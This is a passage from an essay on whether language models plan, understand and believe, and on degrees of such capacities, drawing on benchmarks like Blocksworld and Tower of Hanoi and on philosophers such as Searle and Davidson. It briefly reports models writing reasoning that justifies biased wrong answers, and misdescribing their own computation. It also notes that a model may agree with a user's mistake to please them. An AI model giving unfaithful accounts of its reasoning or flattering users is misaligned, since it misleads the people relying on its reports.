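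Planning can also involve weighing options that one then rejects, and this is harder to detect. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked inside a model choosing between paths for signs that it had worked out where the paths it rejected led. A classifier can appear to find such signs when it is only using information about the chosen path to identify the others by elimination. With this shortcut blocked, the classifier was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As Sion says, this doesn't show that the model ignored the other paths, since the method may have missed the signs.

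### Plans written out in words

A written plan is easier to inspect than internal activity, but it may have little to do with how the model gets its result. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1 rather than the parallel mechanisms it had used. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which Turpin and others biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases the model had probably reached the answer before it wrote the steps.

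A researcher can test whether an agent's written plan guides its actions by editing the plan. For example, if the plan is to book the hotel first and the train second, the researcher can swap the two entries. If the agent still books the hotel first, the written plan wasn't guiding the order of its actions.

Writing out steps probably does help models solve hard problems. A network does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, and Subbarao Kambhampati and others have argued that such a system can't be reasoning in a principled way, because hard problems take more work than easy ones. The argument is sound for a single-token answer, but a model can do more computation by writing more tokens before it answers. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when they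 made planning problems harder to read, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Blocksworld and classical planners

Computer scientists usually use "planning" to mean search, and their standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand can hold one block at a time. The hand can take a block from the table or from another block, as long as nothing is on top of it, and then put it on the table or on another clear block. *ARBOR* (2026) reproduces these rules as worded for language models in PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests.

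Suppose that C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Someone who deals with the two parts of the goal one at a time will have to undo some work. If A goes onto B first, it must come off again before B can move. If B goes onto C first, A is stuck under both. The shortest solution takes six steps:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
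5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A program can check step by step whether any such plan works. A good test also includes goals that no plan can reach. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), ten of the 50 tasks are impossible, for instance because the goal is a tower that would have to loop back on itself.

PlanBench also has a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that this version keeps the structure of each problem but changes the names, so words like "stack" no longer help a model. The new names don't affect a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through the possible states.

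In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary language model solved about 63% of the plain Blocksworld problems, but none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers), solved about 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones. But it solved only about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps.

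PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including much harder Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They compared language models with several classical planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
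|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the planner with ordinary names and nearly as many with random strings. Its written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the renamed domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. But familiarity can't explain the whole result. With random strings, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and also seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141).

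Other results show a larger effect of names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in Blocksworld problems step by step, and a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model always offered a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules. People also find logic puzzles easier when the content is familiar, so a moderate drop is compatible with real search. GPT-4.1's fall from 20 solved tasks to none is much stronger evidence that it depended on the words.

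Solving Blocksworld may not take much search either. Gemini often used a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Unstacking and rebuilding each take at most two actions for every block except one, so n blocks never need more than 4(n − 1) actions, or 1,904 for 477 blocks. Finding a recipe that fits is a sensible way to plan, but Sokoban tests search better because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

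The planners also needed far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while the models needed large clusters of graphics processors. Classical planners still have a clear advantage at finding the shortest plan, which this comparison didn't require.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. The best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player must move a tower of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

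To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

Three disks need 7 moves, and ten need 1,023. The models solved small towers, but had almost no success by about ten disks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written with the help of Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen replied that models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was getting too long, and that their answers gave this reason. When asked for a program that prints the moves, models did well even for 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves. The length of the list doesn't explain all the failures, though. If a move takes about ten tokens, the full solution for ten disks takes about 10,000, well within the 64,000 that the Apple researchers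 allowed.

But a model can also fail because of a single slip. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing the 127 moves for seven disks is 0.999^127 ≈ 0.88, and its chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks is 0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36. At 99% per move, these chances fall to about 0.28 and practically zero. A model could know exactly how to solve the puzzle and still nearly always fail to write out the solution. As Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue more generally in *Going Whole Hog*, poor performance need not mean that the capacity is missing.

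One of Apple's own experiments supports this reading. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same point. The researchers saw this as a further weakness, and it does show that the models were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure. But since the models failed even when given a plan, their difficulty wasn't only in finding one.

A correct program doesn't show that a model can search either, since textbooks have printed the Tower of Hanoi program for decades and the model may have memorised it. The Apple study's river-crossing puzzle is more informative. One model could write out the 31 moves for five disks in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing that takes only 11, so length can't have been the problem. Later models are also better at long lists of moves. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a valid plan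 of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts, more than the Tower of Hanoi requires for ten disks.

### Agents that have to keep to a plan

In all these tests, the model only has to write a plan. Intention matters once a system has to act on a plan over time, as agents do. In a typical agent, the model writes a plan, and the harness stores it and inserts it into later prompts, which the model uses to choose its next action.

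Some of the clearest evidence about whether such plans last comes from tests in which models ran small businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine for long periods. Some runs made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the agent forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule. The agents rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so lost text probably wasn't the main cause.

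In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's office. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when almost all the shop's customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The announcement hardly expressed an intention by Bratman's standards, because it didn't stop the model from considering the next request for a discount. The harness may have left the announcement out of later prompts, or the model may have had it in the prompt and offered discounts anyway.

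Both tests used models that are now old, and agents in 2026 can work on much longer tasks. But their success is weaker evidence of intention than it may seem. Evaluators usually grade the finished work, as Epoch AI did, and an agent can finish a job without being committed to a plan, by deciding afresh at each step what to do next. Little public evidence from 2026 seems to show whether agents work this way or keep to a plan.

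A choice between equally good options could show whether an agent keeps to a plan or decides afresh each time. Suppose an agent has to order paper every day for ten days from either of two identical suppliers. If it chose at random each day, the chance of using the same supplier throughout would be (1/2)^9, or about 0.2%. If it sticks with one supplier, researchers can delete the record of that choice and see whether it starts to switch. They can also test what makes it reconsider. An agent with an intention in Bratman's sense wouldn't reconsider to save a few pence, but would if its supplier went bankrupt.

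Variants of this experiment could show whose plan it is. If the harness contains a rule that blocks every other supplier, the persistence comes from the code. If the harness only displays the earlier choice, and the model keeps to it when it could choose another supplier, the model contributes to the persistence. Researchers could also replace the model halfway through. If the new model reads the file and continues with the same supplier, the plan belongs more to the agent as a whole than to either model. The plan for a rhyme, by contrast, exists in the network's activity while the model writes the line and needs no file.

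Some philosophers will still ask whether an agent that passed all these tests would really intend anything. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models act in a stable enough way to have beliefs and desires. They think models' behaviour in games suggests, but does not establish, that models have the rich plans of action that beliefs and desires would require.

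## What it means for these capacities to come in degrees

Claude can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, but a Claude model running a shop abandoned its decision about discounts within days. Saying that such a system plans to some degree can mean several different things, as can saying that a model partly understands a contract or partly remembers a conversation.

### Six things "partly" can mean

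| Meaning | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Breadth** | How many things the system understands, remembers or can plan | It remembers eight of the ten facts a user mentioned |
| **Depth** | How fully it grasps or retains one thing | It can say that a clause limits a firm's liability, but not why the firm would want it |
| **Reliability** | How often it succeeds | It finds a workable delivery route in seven attempts out of ten |
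| **Closeness to people** | How much its capacity resembles a person's | It can report what happened on Monday, but not as something it went through |
| **Vague boundary** | Where the word starts to apply | It has settled two steps of a trip, and nobody can say whether that amounts to a plan |
| **Uncertainty** | How sure the speaker is | It probably understands the question, but we can't tell |

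A system can be very reliable but have little depth, or the reverse. A pocket calculator multiplies extremely reliably but has no depth of understanding. A language model may retain most of the information in a passage even if it almost never recites the passage correctly.

Resemblance to people is also a poor measure of how much a system understands. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin imagines aliens who have an advanced industrial civilisation but lack our emotions, and perhaps hunger and pain too. We could hardly make sense of their behaviour without crediting them with beliefs, desires and intentions. Despite these differences, they might understand physics better than we do.

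### Sixty per cent confidence is not sixty per cent understanding

Suppose a teacher finds a correct, unsigned exam answer. It must come from Ana, who understands all ten topics in the course, or from Ben, who understands none of them and copied it. From the handwriting, the teacher is 60% confident that Ana wrote it, but neither student understands 60% of the course. A third student, Carla, does understand 60% of it. The teacher has examined her thoroughly and found that she understands only six of the ten topics.

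If the teacher now asks the author of the answer one question on each topic, the author will get ten right or none. Carla will get six. The two figures are easy to mix up because the expected number of correct answers is the same:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

But the two figures change for different reasons. The teacher's confidence could rise to 95% after a second look at the handwriting, without anyone having learned anything, while Carla's 60% will rise only if she studies.

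Being 60% confident that a model understands contract law is different from thinking that it understands 60% of contract law, so it would be a mistake to expect the model to get 60% of a contract right. People can also be uncertain about how much a model understands. For instance, they might think it 60% likely that the model understands most of contract law and 40% likely that it understands only a little.

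### How confident a system is and whether it is a believer

A system's degree of confidence in a claim, which philosophers call a credence, is different from the degree to which the system has beliefs at all. A forecaster with a credence of 50% in rain tomorrow has beliefs in the fullest sense, though she is undecided about the weather. A system that barely qualifies as a believer could still print "I am 99% sure".

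Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three ways to measure a model's credences. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. They can ask the same question many times and count how often an answer recurs. Or they can ask whether a claim is true or false and read the probability the model gives to the token "True".

All three have weaknesses. A stated confidence is one sample from several that the model could have given. The count depends on how the software is set up, and in particular on a setting called temperature, T. The network gives each possible token k a score x_k, and the probability of that token is

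p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T).

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 a model answers "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time, a ratio of 3 to 1. At other temperatures the ratio is 3^(1/T) to 1, so with the same weights the model answers "yes" 90% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 63% of the time at T = 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and sampling from all the tokens, but they say we still lack an account of why the frequencies should reflect credences. Another problem is that the probability of "True" is the probability that this token comes next, whereas a credence is about whether the claim is true.

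Keeling and Street think it plausible, but not established, that models have credences (degrees of confidence in claims) at all. Researchers can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the model has a credence in the sentence. A reading of 75% or 90% doesn't help show this either, because interpreting it as a credence assumes that the model has credences.

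### What the words allow

Linguists call a word gradable if it combines with expressions of degree, as in "very tall" and "taller than". In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally (2005) explain such words in terms of scales. A glass can be half full because fullness has a minimum and a maximum, but a rope can't be "half long" because length has no maximum.

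Gradable words also differ in how far up the scale a thing must be for them to apply. For "expensive", this depends on what the thing is compared with. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but very expensive for something called "Pathfinder", which is also the name of a sport utility vehicle. "Open" and "awake" apply to any amount above zero, so a half-open door is open. "Full" and "dead" strictly apply only at the maximum, so a half-dead plant is not dead.

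Being open or awake is a yes-or-no condition that also comes in degrees. A door is either open or closed, and some open doors are more open than others. Someone can therefore consistently think that there is a definite line between systems that understand and systems that don't, and that some systems understand more than others.

Kennedy and McNally list "understood" among the words that "half" and "mostly" can modify. They also point out that "The meat is half cooked" can mean either that all of the meat is halfway done or that half of it is done and the rest is raw. "The proof is half understood" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that someone roughly understands every step, which is a matter of depth, or that they completely understand half the steps, which is a matter of breadth.

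A thesis can be half written or well written, but only "half" tells us how much of it exists. Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, follows Kennedy and McNally in concluding that "how much" and "how well" use separate scales. This distinction helps explain a long-running argument about the verb "know". The philosopher Jason Stanley observed that one person can regret that something happened more than another person does, but can't know it more than another person does. According to Blome-Tillmann, in *Gradability and Knowledge*, Stanley's argument relies on the principle that a word whose meaning involves a hidden scale will also accept expressions of degree along that scale. Since "know" doesn't accept them, Stanley concluded that its meaning involves no scale of how strong a person's evidence is.

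Dutant replies that "know" does accept some expressions of degree. A newspaper wrote, for instance, that one baseball player knows even better than another that durability matters. Dutant suggests that such comparisons are about how well supported the knowledge is, so both players know that durability matters and neither knows it to a greater degree.

The same tests give different results for the three verbs at issue here.

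| | Understand | Remember | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Partly"** | "She partly understands the proof": some steps, or all of them roughly | "She partly remembers the accident": some of what happened | "She has partly planned the trip": some of the arrangements |
| **"Better than"** | "She understands the proof better than he does": more of it, or more deeply | "She remembers the accident better than he does": in more detail, or more accurately | "She plans trips better than he does": her plans are better |
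| **"Very well"** | "She understands the proof very well": thoroughly | "She remembers the accident very well": clearly | "She planned the trip very well": the plan was good |

When we say that someone plans "better" or "very well", we are rating their plans or their skill at planning. A person who makes a hopeless plan for a trip is planning just as much as a person who makes a good one. So a model that solves more Blocksworld problems than its predecessor plans better, but this doesn't make "it plans" truer of the new model than of the old one.

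Whether a verb allows degrees also depends on what follows it. It is natural to say that someone partly remembers a conversation, but odd to say that she partly remembers that the shop closes at six. A model could therefore remember Monday's conversation to some degree, even though it either remembers or doesn't remember each fact in it. "Understand" allows degrees before a "that" clause more readily than "know" does. Dutant notes that students may "not understand very well" that they still have a choice of dormitory, but can't "not know very well" that they do, and admits he has no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

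Understanding a contract usually takes more than understanding a little of it, since someone can say without contradiction, "She doesn't understand the contract, but she understands some of it." By contrast, "The door isn't open, but it is ajar" is a contradiction, because a door that is even slightly open is open. How much understanding is required seems to vary with the situation, as does the price that counts as "expensive". A tenant may understand a lease well enough to sign it but not well enough to advise other tenants. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model can do with a lease and still disagree about whether it understands the lease, because one is applying the standard for a tenant and the other the standard for a lawyer.

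These results show what English speakers mean, but it is much less clear what they show about minds. According to *Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy*, it is intensely disputed whether the meaning of a word can reveal the nature of the thing it refers to. English speakers can properly say "half dead", but no doctor would cite the phrase as evidence about when life ends. Researchers likewise have to measure whether a network acquires a method gradually or suddenly. In the modular addition experiment, accuracy on unseen sums rose abruptly, but the method behind it had been developing for some time.

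### Simple cases and in-between cases

Several writers have argued that belief has very simple or partial cases. Their arguments also matter for remembering and planning, since someone who remembers that the shop is closed, or plans to go there tomorrow, seems to have beliefs about the shop.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy defends attributing beliefs to something as simple as a thermostat. An adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy considers this a proper use of the idea of belief. He compares it to counting 0 and 1 as numbers. If every set had one member or none, nobody would need numbers, but a theory of numbers works better when it includes 0 and 1. Similarly, a theory of belief should cover thermostats,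 although nobody would invent the theory just for them.

On McCarthy's comparison, a thermostat is fully a believer but has very few beliefs, just as zero is fully a number although one can do little with it. A more serious difficulty is that, for McCarthy, ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only if they are the best way to express what someone knows about it. A child who knows nothing about thermostats finds "it thinks the room is too hot" helpful, but an engineer who knows the circuit doesn't need it. The ascription then seems to depend on how much the speaker knows, and it would be strange for the thermostat's beliefs to depend on that.

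Daniel Dennett used the word "sorta" for partial cases. He thought that minds evolved gradually, without a first creature that suddenly had one, and that a human mind consists of parts that sorta understand things. Those parts consist of simpler parts, and so on down to parts that a simple machine could replace. As Kim reports, Dennett held that comprehension is just a large accumulation of competences. This view makes it easier to see how a full mind could come from mindless parts. But a capacity's gradual evolution doesn't show that every early stage had a little of it. Wings evolved gradually from limbs, and the earliest of those limbs didn't allow any flight.

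Eric Schwitzgebel describes cases of "in-between believing", such as someone slowly forgetting an old roommate's surname. At some point she may fail to recall it when asked, yet still pick it out of a list. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something consists in having a whole set of dispositions. She has only some of them, so he says that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. This differs from being 50% confident, because she might recognise the name with complete certainty. A model that gives the right surname for one wording of a question and a wrong one for another could be a similar case.

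*Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes Andy Egan's example of Capgras delusion, a psychiatric condition. Patients insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't work out the consequences, such as who did it or why. Egan suggests that the state is halfway between believing and imagining. He adds that an attitude can be more or less like a typical belief in many separate respects.

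Shevlin applies this to language models by proposing several continuous dimensions in place of a single category of belief. These might include how readily a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion goes with it. Human beliefs already vary widely. A religious conviction may last a lifetime and form part of a person's identity, while a belief about where one left one's glasses disappears within the hour. Much of what a model learns from a user lasts only while it is in the context window and has no emotion attached, but the model can combine it with knowledge of almost any subject. Shevlin's proposal would let us describe each of these states by its position on the dimensions without first deciding whether it is a belief.

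Kim does something similar for understanding, using three dimensions: how well a system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, how far its reports about those states depend on them, and whether it has subjective experience. Kim gives current models a substantial value on the first, a small one on the second and a question mark on the third. Using a question mark instead of a zero keeps uncertainty separate from degree. The evidence for the second value is less clear. In about 20% of trials in an experiment by a researcher at Anthropic, the most capable model named a concept that the researcher had injected into its activity, significantly more often than in comparable trials with a random pattern. That figure measures how reliably the model reports one kind of change, not how much of its internal activity it can report on.

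### A scale for understanding an algorithm

These proposals name dimensions without explaining how to measure a position on them. Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, offer a scale that one can actually apply, though only to a narrow subject. It measures how well a person or program understands an algorithm, which is a fixed procedure for computing something. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. To find GCD(24, 15), one divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

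24 = 1 × 15 + 9
15 = 1 × 9 + 6
9 = 1 × 6 + 3
6 = 2 × 3 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 3, which is the answer. The scale has five levels.

| Level | What the person or program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Execution** | Get the right answer for simple inputs | Find GCD(24, 15) |
| **2. Step-by-step evaluation** | Give the steps for a particular input | Find GCD(462, 948) and show each step |
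| **3. Representation** | State the procedure for every input | Write a program for the GCD |
| **4. Exemplification or explanation** | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps with 55 |
| **5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning** | Say how changes to the method or the input would matter | Explain why neighbouring Fibonacci numbers take the most steps |

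The answer to the level 4 example is 34. Dividing 55 by 34 leaves 21, dividing 34 by 21 leaves 13, and the remainders continue to shrink as slowly as possible through 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so the method takes eight divisions. These are all Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it in the sequence. Someone could find 34 by trying all 54 candidates, but to answer the level 5 question they would have to see that the remainders shrink most slowly when the smaller number goes into the larger one only once at each step.

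Another level 5 question is whether doubling the larger number always increases the number of divisions. It doesn't, since finding GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions but finding GCD(6, 2) takes only one.

Reid and Vempala gave questions of this kind to students and several versions of GPT, and marked each answer from 0 to 2. The questions covered Euclid's algorithm and another that finds the largest possible flow through a network. They analysed answers from 23 of the 34 students who took part, a small sample for checking that the levels are in the right order. They expected scores to fall from one level to the next and doctoral students to do better than undergraduates.

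The scale mostly measures depth, like Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers of understanding. But Level 1 is limited to inputs that need little time and memory, and Reid and Vempala allow versions in which the system may fail with a certain probability, so those versions also measure reliability. The levels also don't formally include the ones below them. A model could explain Euclid's method well and then make a mistake in a long calculation, much as GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but wrote a verse that didn't rhyme. No single level would describe that model, so one would have to report two results.

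### Why several dimensions may give no single ranking

Suppose examiners score two models, A and B, from 0 to 1 on transfer (success on unfamiliar cases), stability (giving the same answer when the wording changes) and explanation (correctly saying why the answer is right).

| | Transfer | Stability | Explanation | Equal weights | Stability counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
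| **B** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, A scores (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.67 and ranks above B. If stability counts twice, A scores (0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.8)/4 ≈ 0.58 and ranks below B. The ranking changes when stability has more than 1.2 times the weight of each of the others. The models are the same in both cases, so the question "Which one understands more?" has no answer until someone justifies a set of weights.

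A practical purpose can determine how much each dimension counts. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about medicines has good reason to value stability, since patients will ask the same thing in many different ways. That gives the hospital a reason to choose B, but it doesn't support the conclusion that B understands more.

Adding up the scores also assumes that they share a unit, and it isn't obvious that 0.3 of stability and 0.3 of explanation are amounts of the same thing. Kennedy and McNally point out that a man's width can be compared with his height, because both are lengths, but not with his punctuality.

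A third model with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 still comes last whatever the weights, because it is worse than A and B on every dimension. The result is a partial ordering, in which some pairs have a definite order and others have none. Blome-Tillmann mentions "interesting" and "easy" as everyday words that work like this. Two novels can be interesting in such different ways that neither is more interesting than the other, although both are more interesting than a telephone directory.

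An average also doesn't show whether a model meets a minimum score on each dimension. If a model had to score at least 0.5 on every dimension to count as understanding at all, B would qualify and A would not, even though A has the higher average when the dimensions are weighted equally. One could reasonably require this, because an answer that changes whenever the wording does is poor evidence that the model grasps the subject.

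### Whether degrees let everything in

Critics ask what stops thermostats and calculators from having a little belief and understanding if both come in degrees. McCarthy answers that his view doesn't extend to telephones, light switches or calculators, because ascribing beliefs to them doesn't help people express what they know about the machines.

Shevlin considers the harder case of a chess computer, whose moves we can predict quite well by supposing that it wants to win and has beliefs about how. He argues that these "beliefs" apply only to chess, and that a category broad enough to include both them and human beliefs would explain little. A language model's belief-like states cover nearly every subject people write about, combine to produce new ideas and, in agents, guide action. Their ability to combine matters more than their range, because a thousand separate programs, each for a different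 board game, would cover far more than one chess computer but still have nothing like a general understanding of games.

Shevlin also compares the choice of category to the study of vision. The light-sensitive cells of vertebrates and insects work by different mechanisms, so a biologist who wants to explain vision in all animals needs a category broad enough for both. Such a category can still exclude other responses to light. Sunlight changes human skin, for example, but nobody concludes that skin sees a little. It is an open question whether human beliefs and the corresponding states of language models have enough in common to form a useful category, and Shevlin accepts that the search for one may fail.

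A graded view can also include a threshold, as "open" and "awake" do, or give some systems a score of zero. But it has to specify where the threshold or zero lies, and Reid and Vempala's scale shows why. They describe its first three levels as "shallow learning" and acknowledge that a hard-coded script could pass them. Taken literally, their definition implies that a short program understands Euclid's algorithm at level 3 if it computes a GCD, prints its steps and prints its own code. Anyone who thinks the program understands nothing can keep the scale and count only levels 4 and 5 as understanding.

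## Arguments that a system either has these capacities or lacks them

Searle held that people understand stories to different degrees but that computers don't understand them at all. Other philosophers go further and argue that understanding, belief and intention require one another, so a system has either a great deal of them or none.

### Searle's clear cases

Some of Searle's critics objected that understanding has degrees, kinds and levels, and that whether x understands y is often a matter for decision. Searle replied "of course, of course", and said that this had nothing to do with the point at issue. He needed only some clear cases of understanding and some clear cases of none. His reasoning runs:

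1. Although understanding has degrees, some things, such as adding machines, clearly have none.
2. A computer running a program is another such thing, as Searle argued with the Chinese room.
3. So the computer doesn't understand a little. It understands nothing.

The best reply accepts the clear cases and disputes premise 2. A man with no hair is bald and a man with 100,000 hairs isn't, but these cases don't settle whether a man with 5,000 is. Everyone in the debate can agree that an adding machine understands nothing. Searle disagrees with defenders of the systems reply about whether a system that can discuss a story is more like the adding machine or the reader. He also grants that some statements of the form "x understands y" may not be straightforwardly true or false, so he has to show that statements about computers are not among them.

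Searle says that cars and adding machines are "not in that line of business", which is a stronger claim than that their understanding is zero. A silent room has zero loudness but could become louder, whereas a colour is not the kind of thing that can be loud. If computers were like the silent room, a better program might give them a little understanding. Searle thinks no program could be enough, so he has to hold that they are like the colour. That claim depends on his argument that form is not sufficient for content, and someone who rejects that argument can still accept everything he says about degrees.

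### Whether understanding has to be felt

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that Searle, in the room, would know that he didn't understand Chinese because understanding a language feels like something and he would notice that the feeling was missing. In a discussion of his paper, Harnad (2011), in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, says that by "understanding" he means cognitive capacity plus feeling. This gives a second argument:

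1. Nothing understands unless it can feel.
2. The capacity to feel is either present or absent.
3. So a system that can't feel understands nothing, however well it performs.

William Robinson gave the best reply to premise 1 in the same discussion. He imagines a robot without feelings that has done his shopping for years. It knows the bus schedules and which products are reliable, and when it says it has connected his new speakers to the receiver, it has. Robinson finds it implausible that this robot doesn't know what "speaker" means. He also explains Searle's failure to understand Chinese without mentioning feelings. Suppose a note in Chinese tells the man in the room to press a green button if he wants a hamburger. He may hand back a polite answer in perfect Chinese, but however hungry he gets, he won't see any reason to press the button.

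Harnad answers that "understanding" doesn't simply mean acting appropriately. He agrees that a robot with all our abilities would probably understand, but thinks it would probably feel too. He and Robinson therefore expect much the same of such a robot and disagree mainly about what "understand" means. Harnad also believes that a complete explanation of what the robot can do would leave nothing for feeling to explain. If so, feeling makes no testable difference to performance, and Robinson can reasonably ask why the meaning of "understand" should depend on it.

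Harnad's case for premise 1 comes from introspection. "I've lost a pound" can be about money or weight, and Harnad argues in *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011) that meaning one feels different from meaning the other. In *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*, he extends the point to remembering. A person who finally retrieves a forgotten name feels the change, whereas a computer that retrieves a name feels nothing. But Judith Economos told him that wondering whether it will rain next Thursday doesn't feel like anything to her, or any different from wondering about Wednesday. She just knows which day she wondered about. Harnad asks how she could know this without feeling it, but he accepts that introspection is not objective, so it can't settle the disagreement. The premise also fits badly with abilities that people keep when they aren't using them. A person in dreamless sleep feels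 nothing and still understands French. Harnad can reply that she keeps the capacity to feel, but then he is only requiring that she be the kind of thing that can feel, and feeling is no longer part of her understanding of French.

Premise 2 is more plausible. Feelings vary in quality, intensity and duration, and a sedative can dim them, but *Feeling vs. Moving* holds that there is no middle ground between being able to feel something, however faint, and being unable to feel anything. *The Negative Semantic Argument* likewise points out that a patient who is barely conscious still definitely has an experience. Some philosophers think the word "sentient" may be too imprecise to settle every case, a view that *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024) associates with David Papineau. On that view, there might be no answer to whether some very simple animals are sentient.

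Even if both premises are true, understanding can have degrees. If it is capacity plus feeling, and one student has more of the capacity than another, the first student understands more. Feeling would only be a requirement for understanding anything at all. Harnad is also more cautious about language models. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he says that sentience "may be a necessary component for cognition", and his main reason for denying that models understand is that they can't interact with the things their words refer to.

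### Davidson's dog

A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog barks at the foot of the oak, and we naturally say that it believes the cat is up there. Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, borrowed this story from Norman Malcolm and asked what makes the belief one about an oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time. Nothing the dog does seems to show which description fits its belief. As the blog Notes from the Wired explains, even a belief about a tree seems to require some general knowledge, for instance that trees grow, need water and can burn. Davidson's argument, applied to any system, is:

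1. A belief has its content only because of its place in a network of other beliefs.
2. Having beliefs also requires having other attitudes, such as desires and intentions.
3. So no system can have a single isolated belief. It has a whole network of attitudes or none.

The best reply to Davidson's argument is that a system can't have one belief on its own, but it doesn't need a whole network of beliefs either, if "whole" means anything like a normal adult's network. Davidson allowed that there is no fixed list of things a person must believe in order to have beliefs about trees. A four-year-old who thinks that trees sleep at night has fewer beliefs about trees than a botanist, and more mistaken ones, but can still think that the cat is up a tree. In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson conceded that we lack a good way of describing the stages between a child without thoughts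 and a child with them, but this lack of vocabulary doesn't show that there are no such stages.

Davidson also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes the dog. Language models meet at least the outward part of his requirement, and they thoroughly connect "tree" with growing, soil and burning. In *Rational Animals*, he left open whether dolphins or human embryos are rational, and whether computers' origin is all that keeps them from being rational.

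Holism makes attributions to models harder to check, because an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. If a model agrees with a user's mistake, it may share the mistaken belief, or it may believe the user is wrong and want to please them. In a plain conversation, we also have little besides the model's text to help us decide between these readings.

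### The Hog Argument

Cappelen and Dever use the connections between mental capacities to argue that ChatGPT has a mind. They call this the Hog Argument:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Understanding and answering are linked to many other mental capacities.
3. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

Premise 2 consists of seven links.

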